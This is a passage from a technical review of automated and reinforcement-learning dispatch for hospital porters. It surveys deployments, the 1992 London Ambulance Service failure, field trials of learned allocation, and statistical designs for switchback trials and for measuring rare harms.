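For the same reason, a silent trial cannot show whether the policy would gradually leave one wing without porters or let routine jobs pile up. The trial may also underestimate how well the policy would perform. If the dispatcher's choices produce queues that the policy would have avoided, the policy is tested in situations that were rare in its training.

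Silent trials of other systems that order a queue have the same limit. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial of a program that decides which X-rays need attention first. Radiologists and clinicians could not see the program's output, and the findings helped to configure it and prepare its safety documents. But since the program changed nobody's work, the trial could not show whether any patient would have received a faster diagnosis. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes the same point about pathology, where silent use can test speed, data compatibility and failures but cannot directly show that pathologists would have less work.

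People's reactions are also missing. Zhao notes that clinicians may accept, change, delay or ignore a recommendation, so the policy in use depends on both the program and its users. Porters might object to certain assignments, and wards might learn which requests get a quick response, but neither can happen while the proposals are hidden.

The parts of a dispatcher that make predictions are easier to test. Requests arrive whether or not anyone sees the forecast, so the hospital can check a rollout program's forecasts every day. It can also check the program's predicted travel times for every porter the dispatcher actually sent. These checks would reveal a bad forecast before it influenced any job.

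Designers can also start the simulator from a logged disagreement, using the real queue and porter locations at that moment, and run both choices many times. The results still depend on the simulator's accuracy, but the starting points include busy or unusual moments that the simulator might never produce by itself.

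## What happened where dispatch was automated

Several hospitals already let software choose porters, and their experience shows how porters and wards react, which a silent trial cannot. None of the systems described here used reinforcement learning. One hospital in Singapore used another kind of machine learning, and the others, judging by their descriptions, used written rules. These systems provide direct evidence about automated dispatch and the data and people it depends on, but only indirect evidence about learned policies.

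### How the working systems choose a porter

KK Women's and Children's Hospital in Singapore gets more than 350 transport requests a day. Since July 2023, a program has shortlisted up to five porters for each request, and a controller picks one of them, which is level 2 on the scale of automation. According to the hospital's own account, published on the Singaporean health website HealthXchange, the program considers each porter's location, pending jobs, breaks and skills, such as being able to push a trolley bed. The hospital plans to let the program assign jobs by itself later. SingHealth's *Transforming Assignments of Porter Services with Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) describes the program as assigning jobs automatically, which doesn't quite match the hospital's account.

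SingHealth says the program is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The hospital trained it on three years of records and judges it by how often it agrees with the controllers' choices, about 75% of the time. So the program presumably learned to predict what a controller would do. Reinforcement learning would instead have scored assignments by the waits that followed, and could in principle have found better choices than the controllers made.

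Staff also spent months removing wrongly assigned jobs and pandemic-era anomalies from the records so that the program would learn only from "business as usual". This probably improved its predictions for ordinary days, but left it with few examples of a disrupted hospital.

The term "AI" reveals little about how a system works. *Tampa General Hospital using AI to streamline patient experience*, in Becker's Hospital Review, applies it to a platform in Florida that assigns the closest porter with the right equipment, which a written rule can do.

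*Enhancing Hospital Efficiency and Patient Care* (Huang, Chiou and colleagues, 2024) describes a dispatch rule used at Taichung Veterans General Hospital in Taiwan. The hospital installed 350 Bluetooth beacons to locate its porters. Every ten seconds, the software takes the jobs due for pickup in the next three minutes and sorts them by urgency. It then looks for a suitable free porter on the same floor, then on neighbouring floors, then in neighbouring buildings. *Real-Time Location Systems* (Kataria, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) reports that Medanta, a large private hospital near Delhi, also tracks porters by Bluetooth and sends the nearest free one.

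West China Hospital in Chengdu has a more elaborate rule. Zhang, Xue and Shi (2026), in *Development and evaluation of an intelligent centralized transportation dispatching information system*, give its weights. In the basic version, each porter's score is 30% for being online, 20% for being idle, 20% for being near the pickup point, 15% for a light workload, 10% for how long they have been idle, and 5% for grade. The software then proceeds as follows:

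1. It assigns the job to the porter with the highest score if that score is at least 60 and at least 5 points ahead of the next.
2. Otherwise it offers the job to all eligible porters, and anyone may claim it.
3. If nobody has claimed the job after three minutes, it calculates the scores again and assigns the best porter, now requiring only 50 points and a lead of 3.
4. If this also fails, a member of staff takes over.

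Suppose the software rates each factor from 0 to 100, and two idle porters differ only in distance, with the nearer rated 90 and the other 40. The nearer porter leads by 10 points and gets the job. If the nearer porter also has a heavier workload, rated 40 against the other's 90, the lead falls to 2.5 points and the job is left open for porters to claim. The rule leaves close decisions to the porters. Staff can work out why any job went where it did, and Zhang and colleagues state that the system involves no machine learning.

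Quzhou People's Hospital, also in China, combines the same two methods. A rule engine assigns jobs by urgency, qualifications, workload and route, and porters can also "grab" jobs on their phones (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation of an intelligent inpatient transportation system in a large tertiary hospital*).

The smallest change was at a hospital that already dispatched porters through its electronic medical record and added a preference for nearby ones. *Improved Intrahospital Transport Time via Proximity-Based Staff Assignments* reports the results, but this section draws on a machine-written summary of the paper.

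### The results that hospitals report

| System | Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| KK, Singapore | Before and after | Assigning a job takes 10 seconds instead of 45; waits 5–10% shorter |
| Taichung | Telephone dispatch in the same months | 26.5% of daytime jobs late, compared with 41.0% |
| West China | Incomplete older records | Median time to assign 0.57 minutes instead of 4.56; to complete, 24.3 instead of 45.5 |
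| Quzhou | None | Department means ranging from 35 to 138 minutes |
| Medanta | Before and after | Turnaround 20 minutes instead of 28 in one wing, 18 instead of 26 in the other |
| Proximity rule in the medical record | Before and after, adjusted | Completion time 5% shorter; 16% fewer jobs over 45 minutes |

In Singapore, the shorter waits may come entirely from faster assignment. Assigning a porter 35 seconds sooner shortens the wait by 5–10% if porters usually take about 6 to 12 minutes to arrive. HealthXchange attributes the shorter waits to faster assignment, so its account is no evidence that the program chooses better porters than the controllers did. At 350 requests a day, the program saves controllers more than three hours of work daily, and one team leader said she now had time to handle telephone requests and prepare reports.

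The largest comparison is from Taichung, with 23,464 daytime jobs under the beacon system and 132,525 under telephone dispatch in 2021. Both methods ran in the same months, so a quiet season or a change in staffing cannot easily explain the difference. But the hospital did not assign jobs to the two methods at random. In the first two months, the beacon system received a small share of routine jobs. In the next phase, according to one of the paper's descriptions, it received emergencies for which a porter could reach the pickup point within 15 minutes. Jobs with a porter nearby are more likely to be on time under any method.

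In the final phase, the beacon system was meant to handle every job from 6 p.m. to 10 p.m. for 17 evenings. About 77% of jobs went back to telephone dispatch because the system had not arranged a pickup in time. Huang and colleagues report that 28% of the beacon jobs and 36% of the telephone jobs were late. This comparison is unfair to the telephone dispatchers, who received the jobs that the beacon system had already failed to place.

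Counting both groups together removes that problem. About 34% of all jobs were late on those 17 evenings, compared with 49% over all November and December evenings. This suggests a real improvement, but the 17 evenings also had fewer jobs (about 260 each, compared with an average of 320), which would have shortened waits anyway.

The other evening results are hard to interpret because the two methods were probably handling jobs with very different deadlines. In January, beacon jobs took an average of 44 minutes to dispatch and telephone jobs took 21, yet 45% of jobs were late under each method. Over the summer, the hospital scaled back and then paused evening use because it was worried about the effect on the service. By October, beacon jobs took 82 minutes to dispatch but were late less often than telephone jobs.

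At West China, the median completion time fell by 21 minutes but the time to assign a job fell by only 4, so faster assignment accounts for at most about a fifth of the difference. The software also merges trips along the same route, which may have helped. However, the older figures come from incomplete paper logs that may cover different kinds of jobs, and Zhang and colleagues say their comparison does not show that the system caused the improvement. They also excluded records made while the system was malfunctioning, the hours that matter most for judging its safety.

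West China reports more than 20,000 tasks a day for 334 transport staff, or about 60 each if everyone worked every day. Many of these tasks must be items carried on shared rounds rather than separate journeys, so the hospital's completion time per task can't be compared directly with a time per journey elsewhere.

The Quzhou study has no comparison. Its abstract gives 15,543 requests from 31 August to 30 September 2024, but its results give 15,443, of which 503 lacked essential times. In hand and foot surgery and trauma orthopaedics, patients arrived on average 45 minutes before their scheduled time. Jiang and colleagues present this as a neutral measure of performance, but patients who arrive early still have to wait.

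The staff and patient satisfaction scores at Quzhou, about 70 in October 2022 and 90 in September 2024, are not comparable because the hospital changed the questionnaire in between. The newer score adds up items with different point values, including one for keeping 90% of transport staff online in the app. A hospital that used this score as a reward would partly be rewarding use of the system itself.

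Medanta's turnaround figures exclude any time spent trying to reach a porter, because Kataria and colleagues measure from the moment one is assigned. This may understate the benefit of the new system, since unanswered calls were a serious problem before. But for the earlier period, the paper also gives averages of 5 minutes to get a porter and 15 to complete a request. These add up to 20 minutes, not 26 or 28, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

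### Separating the dispatch rule from everything else that changed

At Medanta, porters began wearing tracking tags, nurses began entering requests digitally, and unanswered requests began going automatically to the next porter or a team leader. A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of these changes, along with any change in demand or staffing and any extra effort by porters who know they are being timed.

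The proximity rule comes closest to testing the algorithm alone, because requests were already electronic and staffing did not increase. Completion times fell by 5% under that rule, compared with about 30% at Medanta and 47% at West China, where much more changed. These hospitals differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the pattern suggests that better information and communication contribute more than the dispatch rule does. A hospital that still dispatches by telephone could get most of that benefit from electronic requests and a simple rule.

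Suppliers' success stories often involve even more simultaneous changes. Crothall (2026), a contractor, reports that Mount Sinai Queens in New York more than doubled its yearly transports while turnaround improved. The hospital also moved the work from clinicians to a specialised transport department. Crothall's *ACCOUNT SPOTLIGHT* also lists new training and regular meetings with nurses and union representatives, so these accounts don't show what the software contributed.

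TeleTracking's *Case Study* of Regions Hospital in Minnesota reports that the dispatch logic was ineffective because the hospital's 27 porters often waited in break rooms. When all the free porters are in one place, choosing the nearest saves no time. The company reports that average job times later fell from 20 minutes to 13.5, with five fewer full-time posts. But the hospital had also set a higher productivity standard and moved staff to busy periods.

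Robot suppliers make similar claims. One company says its system cut the delivery time for chemotherapy at Sheba Medical Center in Israel from 40 minutes to 14. Its announcement doesn't include the number of deliveries, the dates, or when timing started and stopped. If timing started when the robot left the pharmacy, for example, the figure omits any wait for someone to load it. The announcement also leaves out how much staff time each delivery takes. In the Freiburg simulation, a robot trip still needed about six minutes of porters' time.

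For hospitals considering robots, Siwek and Świetlicka recommend logging lift traffic by time of day, including passengers, boarding delays and direction of travel. A supplier's trial on a quiet lift would be a poor guide to how the same robot performs during visiting hours.

Dispatch also has little influence over some delays. *Improving Hospital Transportation at the Boston Medical Center* (Lott and Gu, 2024), a student project, found that delays and cancellations came mainly from causes outside the transport team, such as nurses or patients not being ready and how the emergency department was organised. If a hospital fixes these problems while it installs new software, the software will appear to have shortened the waits.

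A hospital could help separate the effects of the changes by introducing them one at a time, starting with electronic requests, adding tracking some months later, and turning on the new rule last. It would still be comparing different months, so a randomised comparison is better for the last step.

### Few of these studies counted harm

Quzhou reports no misidentified patients and one fall from a bed in 2023. System-related delays made up 6.7% of recorded complaints, and most of those delays involved the emergency department. If the report of no misidentified patients covers all 14,940 requests analysed, the 95% upper limit on the misidentification rate is about one in 5,000. That assumes staff reported every case, and Jiang and colleagues warn that manual reporting may miss some. There are no earlier figures for comparison, so the effect of automation on safety is unknown.

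Zhang and colleagues collected adverse-event reports at West China but published no counts. They warn that staff reported events voluntarily, so the counts would be too low, and that a change in reporting habits could look like a change in safety. *Practice and Exploration of Building an Intelligent Logistics Transportation System* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an 18% fall in transfer time and a 2% fall in adverse events at West China Second University Hospital. It is unclear from the abstract whether the 2% is a relative fall or a difference in percentage points. If adverse events were rare, a fall of two percentage points would be a large improvement, but a relative fall of 2% would be too small to distinguish from chance without a great many events.

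The accounts from Taichung, Medanta and Singapore include no counts of patient harm. Huang and colleagues limited their final phase to 17 evenings because full control might put patients at risk, and they left patient outcomes to future research.

Adverse events during transport are common enough to measure. *Effectiveness of the graded transport mode for the intrahospital transport*, which studied a change other than automated dispatch, cites a meta-analysis in which 26.2% of critically ill patients had a mild or moderate adverse event while being moved. At that rate, a few hundred transfers can be enough to reveal a difference. Deaths are much less informative. In the same study, 16.6% of 380 patients in one group and 17.6% of 420 in the other died within 30 days, a difference well within chance.

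A dispatcher can also influence some harms more than others. Sending an untrained porter to a monitored patient is a dispatch error, whereas collecting the wrong patient is usually a failure of bedside checks. One hospital that Klein and Thielen visited checks five details: the patient's place on the ward layout, place on the room plan, number, name and date of birth. A hospital that counts both kinds of harm together could credit the dispatcher with a reduction that came from better identity checks.

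### Manual dispatch has its own delays and errors

Before Medanta introduced tracking, its staff recorded 285 calls for porters during a three-week trial. Porters answered 110 of them and missed 175. Some patients and relatives grew impatient and took the wheelchairs into the lifts themselves. A record of completed jobs would leave out the missed calls and the trips made without a porter.

In Taichung, telephone dispatchers had to phone around to find a free porter or wait for one to return to the service centre. During 2021, 41% of their daytime jobs and 52% of their evening ones were late, although some of the evening jobs came to them only after the beacon system had failed. Based on the older logs, dispatchers at West China appear to have typically taken more than four minutes to assign a job.

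Automatic dispatch can also be worse than dispatch by staff. Anderson and Vasson (2021), in *Lean Management System*, found "a lot of waste" in the automatic assignment of jobs at the Greater Baltimore Medical Center. In radiology, about 290 jobs a month exceeded the target turnaround of 24.75 minutes, and the project aimed to reduce waits by considering proximity and priority.

A hospital should compare the risk of a learned policy with the actual record of the method the policy would replace. If it has no such record, it needs to count unanswered calls, late jobs and unsafe assignments before it changes anything, so that it doesn't mistake existing problems for new ones.

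### When people depart from the assignment

At the London hospital that Heydari and colleagues studied, the software sends the nearest porter, but coordinators sometimes ignore its choice and look for a free porter by walkie-talkie. Heydari and colleagues don't report how often this happens, why, or with what effect. Finding a porter took 5.4 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10.7, so a minority of searches must have been very long. These figures don't separate the coordinators' choices from the software's.

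A coordinator can be right to override the software, for example when a ward has just rung to say that the patient isn't ready. The override does harm if it leaves the software's records wrong. Suppose a coordinator radios porter A at 10:00 with a 15-minute job and doesn't enter it. At 10:02, an urgent request comes in nearby. The software still lists A as free and assigns A the urgent job, although porter B could have been there in four minutes. Unless A refuses or somebody notices, the patient waits until at least 10:15. Recording the first job would have prevented the delay.

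An ambulance study provides some evidence that departures from a transport rule need not hurt patients. In a South Korean city, crews often broke a rule that patients in cardiac arrest should go to the nearest hospital. *Impact of Violations of the Shortest Distance-Based Transport Protocol for Intra-Arrest* found that these patients spent longer in transfer, but their total time before reaching hospital was about the same and their outcomes were no worse. The researchers could not rule out unmeasured differences, such as the time crews spent choosing a hospital. The study is also weak evidence about departures from a rule that considers more than distance.

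In Quzhou and at West China, porters can choose some of their jobs. This lets them use knowledge the software lacks, such as which lift is quickest. Porters might also leave heavy patients and remote wards until last, since they have little reason to claim unpleasant jobs. Quzhou includes difficulty and distance when it measures porters' performance, which may reduce the problem. Neither study reports how long unclaimed jobs waited or what kinds of jobs they were.

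A short list of reasons on the override screen would be more useful than comparing waits after overrides with other waits, which would be as misleading as it is in a silent trial. If dispatchers keep selecting "patient not ready", the hospital should add information about patient readiness to the software, whereas frequent selection of "porter refused" would indicate a different problem.

### The London Ambulance Service, 1992

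The best-known failure of automated dispatch was at the London Ambulance Service, which dispatched on paper until the early 1990s. A call-taker wrote down the details and found the address in a map book, and a conveyor belt took the form to colleagues who looked for duplicate calls and chose a vehicle. The new automated system was supposed to track every vehicle, record whether it was free, and find the nearest suitable one. It relied on location equipment and on crews pressing buttons in the cab to report each stage of a job.

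The service switched to the new system across London on 26 October 1992. The official inquiry by Page, Williams and Boyd, *Report of the Inquiry into the London Ambulance Service* (1993), describes a chain of failures:

1. **Incomplete vehicle data.** Radio messages failed to get through, and some crews pressed the wrong buttons or took a different vehicle from the one recorded. Early in the morning, there were few enough calls for staff to correct the errors.
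2. **Poor assignments.** As calls increased, the computer sent some vehicles that were not the closest, and sent more than one to the same incident. This left fewer vehicles for the next calls.
3. **Exception messages.** The computer asked staff to deal with every case that did not fit its records. They could not keep up, unanswered messages produced more messages, and new ones pushed older ones off the screen. The system slowed down.
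4. **Repeat calls.** People whose ambulance had not arrived rang again. This added to the queue of calls, and staff did not recognise all the duplicates.
5. **Frustrated crews.** Crews used the radio more, which blocked the channels, and reported their status less reliably. The vehicle data got worse, and the cycle began again.

On the afternoon of 27 October, the service returned to a partly manual method. The computer still recorded and printed calls, but people chose the vehicles. This worked reasonably well until the early hours of 4 November, when the system froze. A programmer had left in code that used up a little of the server's memory every time the service sent out a vehicle. The backup server did not take over, and staff went back to paper.

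Newspapers attributed 20 to 30 deaths to the delays, but nobody has confirmed that figure. The inquiry found that on the first two days the number of genuine emergencies was not unusual and the computer largely did what its designers intended. Their design needed nearly perfect information about the vehicles, and they had not planned for what would happen without it.

### Which links could recur with a learned policy

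The first two links could recur in any hospital that tracks its porters, however it decides which one to send. A policy acts on the recorded state, which is wrong when a porter's phone battery is flat or a porter is doing an unrecorded job. If about a tenth of jobs get a second porter by mistake, waits increase much as they would with extra demand. In the one-porter case, 15% more work tripled the wait for routine jobs.

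A learned policy may be more vulnerable than a simple rule when porter status data is wrong or missing. If it was trained in a simulator that always had every porter's correct location, it never learned what to do when a porter listed as free does not respond. It may also use one porter's position to decide what the others should do, so one wrong record could affect several assignments. Designers can test this before the policy goes live by deleting or delaying some status messages in the simulator. They should test the baseline rule on the same faulty data and compare how fast each method's performance deteriorates.

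Exception messages depend on the software around the policy, and safeguards can add more. The software alerts a member of staff when the mask leaves no permitted porter for a job or when a job passes its maximum wait. On an ordinary day there might be a few of these alerts an hour. In a surge they arrive close together, while the person who receives them is also answering the telephone. The software should combine repeated alerts about the same job and keep the most urgent at the top. A simulation can count the alerts per hour under heavy demand, and somebody can then check whether one person could handle them.

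Repeat calls are easier to control in a hospital than in a city, because software can match requests by patient number. Ward staff can still relabel a late job as urgent or enter it again under another category. Porters who lose confidence in the assignments might also stop updating their status, as the ambulance crews did.

The server froze on 4 November for reasons unrelated to how the system chose vehicles. London's staff could return to paper because they had used it until recently. A hospital would lose that advantage after years of automated dispatch without manual practice.

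## Live trials of learned allocation and how to run one in a hospital

Limited searches of preprints, PubMed and the web in October 2026 found no published live trial in which a policy trained by reinforcement learning dispatched hospital porters or delivery robots, though one may exist. The closest hospital case is the Singapore program described by SingHealth, but it learned to classify past assignments. The studies of automated dispatch in Chinese hospitals had no randomised comparison. Navenio's *NHSx AI Award*, a supplier's account, reports nearly 290,000 tasks at ten English NHS sites under software that the company calls AI-driven, but software can be described that way without having learned its dispatch rule.

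The best live evidence comes from programs that share out other scarce things: phone calls, virus tests, cars and ambulances.

### Phone calls to mothers in India

The Indian charity ARMMAN sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages about health. Many stop listening, and health workers can call only a few of them each week. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) tested a program that chose whom to call.

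The program models each woman as a Markov decision process with two states, listening and not listening. She counts as listening if she hears more than 30 seconds of at least one message that week. Her chance of changing state depends on whether a worker calls her, but she can also change without a call, which is what "restless" means. The program estimated these probabilities from records of 4,238 earlier participants. It then ranks the women by their Whittle index, the smallest bonus for not calling a woman that would make calling and not calling equally good. A woman ranks low if she would probably start listening again without a call, or if a call would not get her to listen again.

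Mate and colleagues randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups and followed them for seven weeks. Workers made an average of 225 calls a week in each of two groups, choosing whom to call with the program in one and by date of enrolment in the other. The third group got no extra calls and lost 1,944 woman-weeks of listening compared with its starting level. Calls chosen by the program prevented 622 of these losses (32%), or one for every 2.5 calls. Calls made in order of enrolment prevented 101 (5%), or one for every 16.

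The difference between the program and no calls was statistically significant (p = 0.044). Mate and colleagues also describe the difference between the program and the enrolment order as significant, but its p-value was 0.098, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A hospital that already has a dispatch rule would care most about this second difference, for which the evidence is weaker.

A mistake by the program wasted a call or left a woman without one, but every woman still received the automated messages and could ask for a call. The program could not exceed its weekly quota or have the same woman called again too soon. Each group had its own quota, so calls to one group did not reduce the number available to another, which kept the comparison fair.

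The charity put the system into regular use in April 2022, and it has since served more than 350,000 mothers, according to Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*. In a second randomised trial, with 9,000 women, a program of the original type, trained to make accurate predictions, prevented 10% of the losses. A newer version, trained directly to choose useful calls, prevented 31%. The second trial had different women and more calls per woman, but the fall from 32% to 10% still shows how much results can vary between trials.

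Listening is only a proxy for health, so the researchers later surveyed mothers from a randomised study of 34,453 women. The interviewers did not know which women had received a call. Women who had received one scored an average of 0.31 for still taking calcium pills after the birth, compared with 0.24 for similar women in the control group (p = 0.041). For iron pills, the scores were 0.28 and 0.23 (p = 0.098). This evidence is modest because only about half of the women contacted completed the interview, which also covered other health topics. Hospitals rarely check whether their own proxy, shorter porter waits, leads to better care.

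### Virus tests at the Greek border

In the summer of 2020, Greece could test only about a sixth of arriving households for COVID-19. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues) describes Eva, a program that chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry from August to November. It grouped travellers mainly by country and region, estimated the infection rate in each group from about two weeks of results, and gave most of the tests to the groups with the highest estimates. It kept some tests for groups with few recent results so that it could detect sudden outbreaks in them.

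During the peak season, Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as rules based on each country's published cases, deaths or positive tests would have. These gains are estimates because Bastani and colleagues did not run a rival policy at any airport on any day. They calculated the gains by reweighting Eva's own results, as in importance sampling.

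The advantage over random testing fell to 1.36 in October, when Greece could test 31% of arrivals instead of 18%. Choosing who gets a resource matters less when there is nearly enough for everyone. This may also be why the Boston simulation, with one robot for every three beds, showed such small gains.

A missed infection could spread in Greece, and an unnecessary test meant a day or two of isolation for a healthy traveller. Officials capped the number of tests Eva could assign at each entry point. Eva could only recommend which countries' travellers should need a negative test before arrival, and the government decided. The researchers met the government's COVID-19 committee twice a week. They gave each group of travellers a simple risk score so that officials could see why Eva had assigned a test that looked wasteful.

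### Ride-hailing at Lyft and DiDi

Ride-hailing is closer to porter dispatch because every trip moves the driver. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, explain how Lyft added reinforcement learning to its dispatch. Every few seconds, a matching program pairs waiting riders with available drivers so that the total weight of the pairs is as large as possible. Learning sets only the weights:

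$$w=r+(1-p)\big(\gamma^d V(s')-V(s)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the expected fare, $p$ the chance of a cancellation, $d$ the length of the trip and $\gamma$ the discount factor. $V(s)$ is what a driver can expect to earn from the current place and time onward, and $V(s')$ is the same for the destination. If $V(s)$ is \$200 and $p=0.1$, a \$15 trip to a quiet suburb, where the discounted value is \$190, has a weight of 6. A \$12 trip to an airport that is short of drivers, where the discounted value is \$205, has a weight of 16.5, so the program ranks the airport trip higher despite its lower fare. In a hospital, the destination's value could reflect how soon the next urgent request is likely to come from there.

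In Lyft's trials, the share of requests for which it found no driver fell by 13% and rider cancellations fell by 3%. The company estimates that this brought in more than \$30 million a year, and it introduced the method everywhere in 2021. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) reports that drivers' total income rose by more than 1.3% when the Chinese company DiDi tested a similar system in several cities, and that DiDi has since made the system its main dispatch method in one large foreign market.

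Lyft's program keeps learning while in use, which makes it harder to predict. The company limited this risk by adding up values for zones and times of day instead of using a deep network, which it considered too opaque for such a critical system. An early version still recommended a fair number of poor matches because it ignored some details of the market. DiDi's system removes pairings that seem likely to end in a cancellation.

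Mistakes at either company mostly mean longer waits or lost fares, and a rider who is tired of waiting can order another car, which a patient waiting for a scan can't do. These trials are good evidence that a learned policy can improve on a well-tuned dispatch method, but they provide little evidence about patient safety.

### Advice to ambulance dispatchers in Sweden

The closest medical trial, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), tested advice from a program that predicts from the call notes how ill each patient is. The program was not trained by reinforcement learning. When several patients were waiting and an ambulance came free, the software either showed the dispatcher which patient had the highest risk score or did not, at random.

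The trial covered 1,245 such situations in two Swedish regions. With the advice, the first ambulance went to the sickest patient 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.5% without it. The researchers judged sickness by the first vital signs measured afterwards and counted ties as correct. The odds ratio was 1.28, with a 95% interval from 1.00 to 1.63, so the true effect could be close to zero. The researchers had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped early because the study had to be included in a doctoral thesis.

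The trial included only patients a nurse had already rated as low priority, and the regions usually kept an ambulance in reserve for urgent calls. Dispatchers discussed each choice with the nurses and could ignore the advice. The dispatchers also excluded situations where the patients' locations affected the decision. These limits made the trial safer, but it did not test the trade-off between urgency and distance that a porter dispatcher makes all day.

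### Why randomising single porter requests misleads

In the Swedish trial, one ambulance was sent regardless of the random choice. If a hospital randomised each porter request to a learned policy or the old rule, both methods would draw on the same porters, and a porter sent to one ward would be unavailable to another. Trial designers call this interference, and Zhao describes it as people being coupled through capacity.

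The one-porter queue, with ten-minute jobs, a utilisation of 0.8 and a mean wait of 40 minutes, shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose the new policy does nothing except put its own requests ahead of the others, and the hospital gives it a random half of them. Each half then has a load of 0.4, and the waits are

$$\frac{8}{1-0.4}=13 \text{ minutes}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{8}{(1-0.4)(1-0.8)}=67\text{ minutes}.$$

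The mean wait over all requests is still 40 minutes, even though the trial would show that the policy cuts waits by 80%. If the hospital gave every request to the policy, there would be no other requests to overtake, and everyone would wait 40 minutes.

Interference can also hide a benefit. If the learned policy leaves porters in better places, requests assigned by the old rule also get a nearby porter, and both groups improve equally. Azagirre and colleagues give this as their reason for not splitting Lyft's users into two groups.

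### Alternating two policies in one hospital

A switchback trial avoids this by running one policy across the whole hospital for a block of time, then the other. Lyft ran its trials this way. In its simplified example, Lyft randomly picks the policy for one hour, uses the other in the next, and swaps them in the same hours of the following week, so each policy runs during the same hours on the same weekdays.

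After a switch, though, the queue and the porters' positions still reflect the previous policy. At Lyft, most measures needed two to three hours to settle, so the company used blocks of more than four hours and discarded the data around each switch. For a hospital, queueing theory gives a rough guide. With $c$ porters, $a$ of them busy on average, and exponential job times with mean $m$, the effect of the old policy eventually shrinks by about 63% in every period of length

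$$\tau=\frac{m}{(\sqrt{c}-\sqrt{a})^2}.$$

With ten porters, ten-minute jobs and a utilisation of 0.8, $\tau$ is about 90 minutes. A 15% rise in demand increases it to 10 hours. The table shows how much of the true difference between two policies a trial would measure if it strictly alternated them and the previous policy's effect faded at the rate set by $\tau$ from the moment of the switch.

| Design | Utilisation 0.80 | Utilisation 0.92 |
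|---|---|---|
| 4-hour blocks, all data | 35% | 1% |
| 8-hour blocks, all data | 63% | 5% |
| 8-hour blocks, first 4 hours discarded | 95% | 24% |
| 24-hour blocks, first 4 hours discarded | 99% | 47% |

Blocks that are too short make a policy's benefits and harms look smaller than they are. The problem is worst during a surge, when the hospital most needs to detect harm.

A sensible design is to switch policies at 4 a.m., when few jobs are waiting, and keep the same policy for 24 hours. The hospital pairs each weekday with the same weekday a week later and tosses a coin to decide which of the two gets the learned policy. It counts each request under the policy in force when the request arrived, so a dispatcher cannot improve one policy's figures by holding an awkward job until after the switch. Spangler and colleagues expected similar attempts to get around the assignment in Sweden, so their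 software put the same patients back in the same group if a dispatcher tried again in the hope of getting advice.

The analysis has to treat each day as one observation, because requests on the same day are affected by the same staff shortages and broken lifts. Suppose an eight-week trial gives 28 pairs of days with 360 requests a day, and the mean wait on a given weekday varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. The 95% margin on the difference between policies is then about ±1.6 minutes. If individual waits have a standard deviation of 12 minutes, an analyst who treats all 20,160 requests as independent would report a margin of ±0.3 minutes, which is far too narrow.

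Small gains take a long time to confirm. A 5% gain, as in the Boston simulation, would cut a 12-minute wait by 0.6 minutes. Narrowing the margin of error to that size would take about 190 pairs of days, or just over a year. Adjusting for the number of requests and porters each day should shorten the trial somewhat.

The count should include every request on the learned policy's days, even those where a dispatcher overrode the policy or the fallback rule took over. If the analysis leaves those requests out, a policy that fails whenever the hospital is busy will look good.

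### Introducing a policy site by site

A policy that changes every day gives staff little chance to adapt to it. Wards may need weeks to discover that labelling requests as urgent gets a quicker response, so a switchback trial would probably miss this change in behaviour.

A staggered introduction, also called a stepped-wedge trial, keeps the policy in place for longer. Suppose six hospitals use their old rule for four weeks. After that, one hospital switches permanently to the learned policy every four weeks, in random order. If late jobs fall from 12% to 9% at the first hospital after its switch, and from 12% to 10% at the other five over the same weeks because winter is ending, the policy accounts for only about one of the three percentage points.

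If six hospitals switch to the learned policy one at a time, a problem at the first can be found before the other five switch. With only six sites, though, one lift repair could noticeably change the result, and once the last hospital has switched, none remains for comparison. Each site also needs its own silent trial beforehand, since a policy that works in one building may not suit another. Wings of a single hospital can serve as the sites only if they have separate porters and lifts, because otherwise dispatch decisions in one wing affect the others.

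### How many uneventful transports are enough

A trial can compare waits within months, but serious harm is much rarer. The limit for faults in a silent trial applies to harm too, with transports in place of days. If each transport has an independent probability $p$ of harm, the chance of seeing none in $n$ transports is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

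$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A hospital needs 30,000 transports without harm to rule out a harm rate above 1 in 10,000, which takes 60 days at 500 transports a day. A switchback trial takes 120 days because the learned policy runs on only half of them. If one harmful event occurs, the hospital needs about 47,400 transports instead.

The Swedish monitoring committee identified no safety problems. The group that received advice included roughly 620 situations, so this result rules out only a rate of safety problems above about 1 in 200 situations.

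The number must also refer to the patients at risk. If 2% of transports involve a monitored patient, there are 10 such transports a day, and it would take more than eight years to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 among them.

Harm also tends to cluster, because a frozen server or a failed lift can endanger several patients in an hour. Hundreds of transports on quiet days provide little evidence about such an hour. A common correction multiplies the required number of transports by $1+(k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of transports per day and $\rho$ is the correlation between harms on the same day. With $k=500$, a correlation of only 0.002 doubles the 60 days to 120. In the extreme case, where harm depends entirely on what kind of day it is, the hospital has to count days instead of transports, and 60 days without harm rule out only a rate above one bad day in 20.

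Under-reporting increases the number of transports needed. If staff report one harmful event in five, the hospital needs 150,000 transports without a report, which takes 300 days, or 600 with the doubling for clustering. The hospital can estimate the reporting rate by checking a random sample of transports against the patients' notes. Staff may report more carefully once they know a trial is under way, so these checks should start before the trial.

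All this rules out a high rate of harm but doesn't show that the new policy is as safe as the old one. To detect a doubling in the rate of harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000 transports with 80% power, a hospital would need about 235,000 transports under each policy, even if harmful events were independent and all of them were reported. At 500 transports a day, that would take two and a half years. Trials therefore also have to count warning signs that are more common than harm, such as urgent jobs that start late and porters sent without the right training. These signs are useful only if they lead to harm about as often under both policies, which nobody has established for porters.

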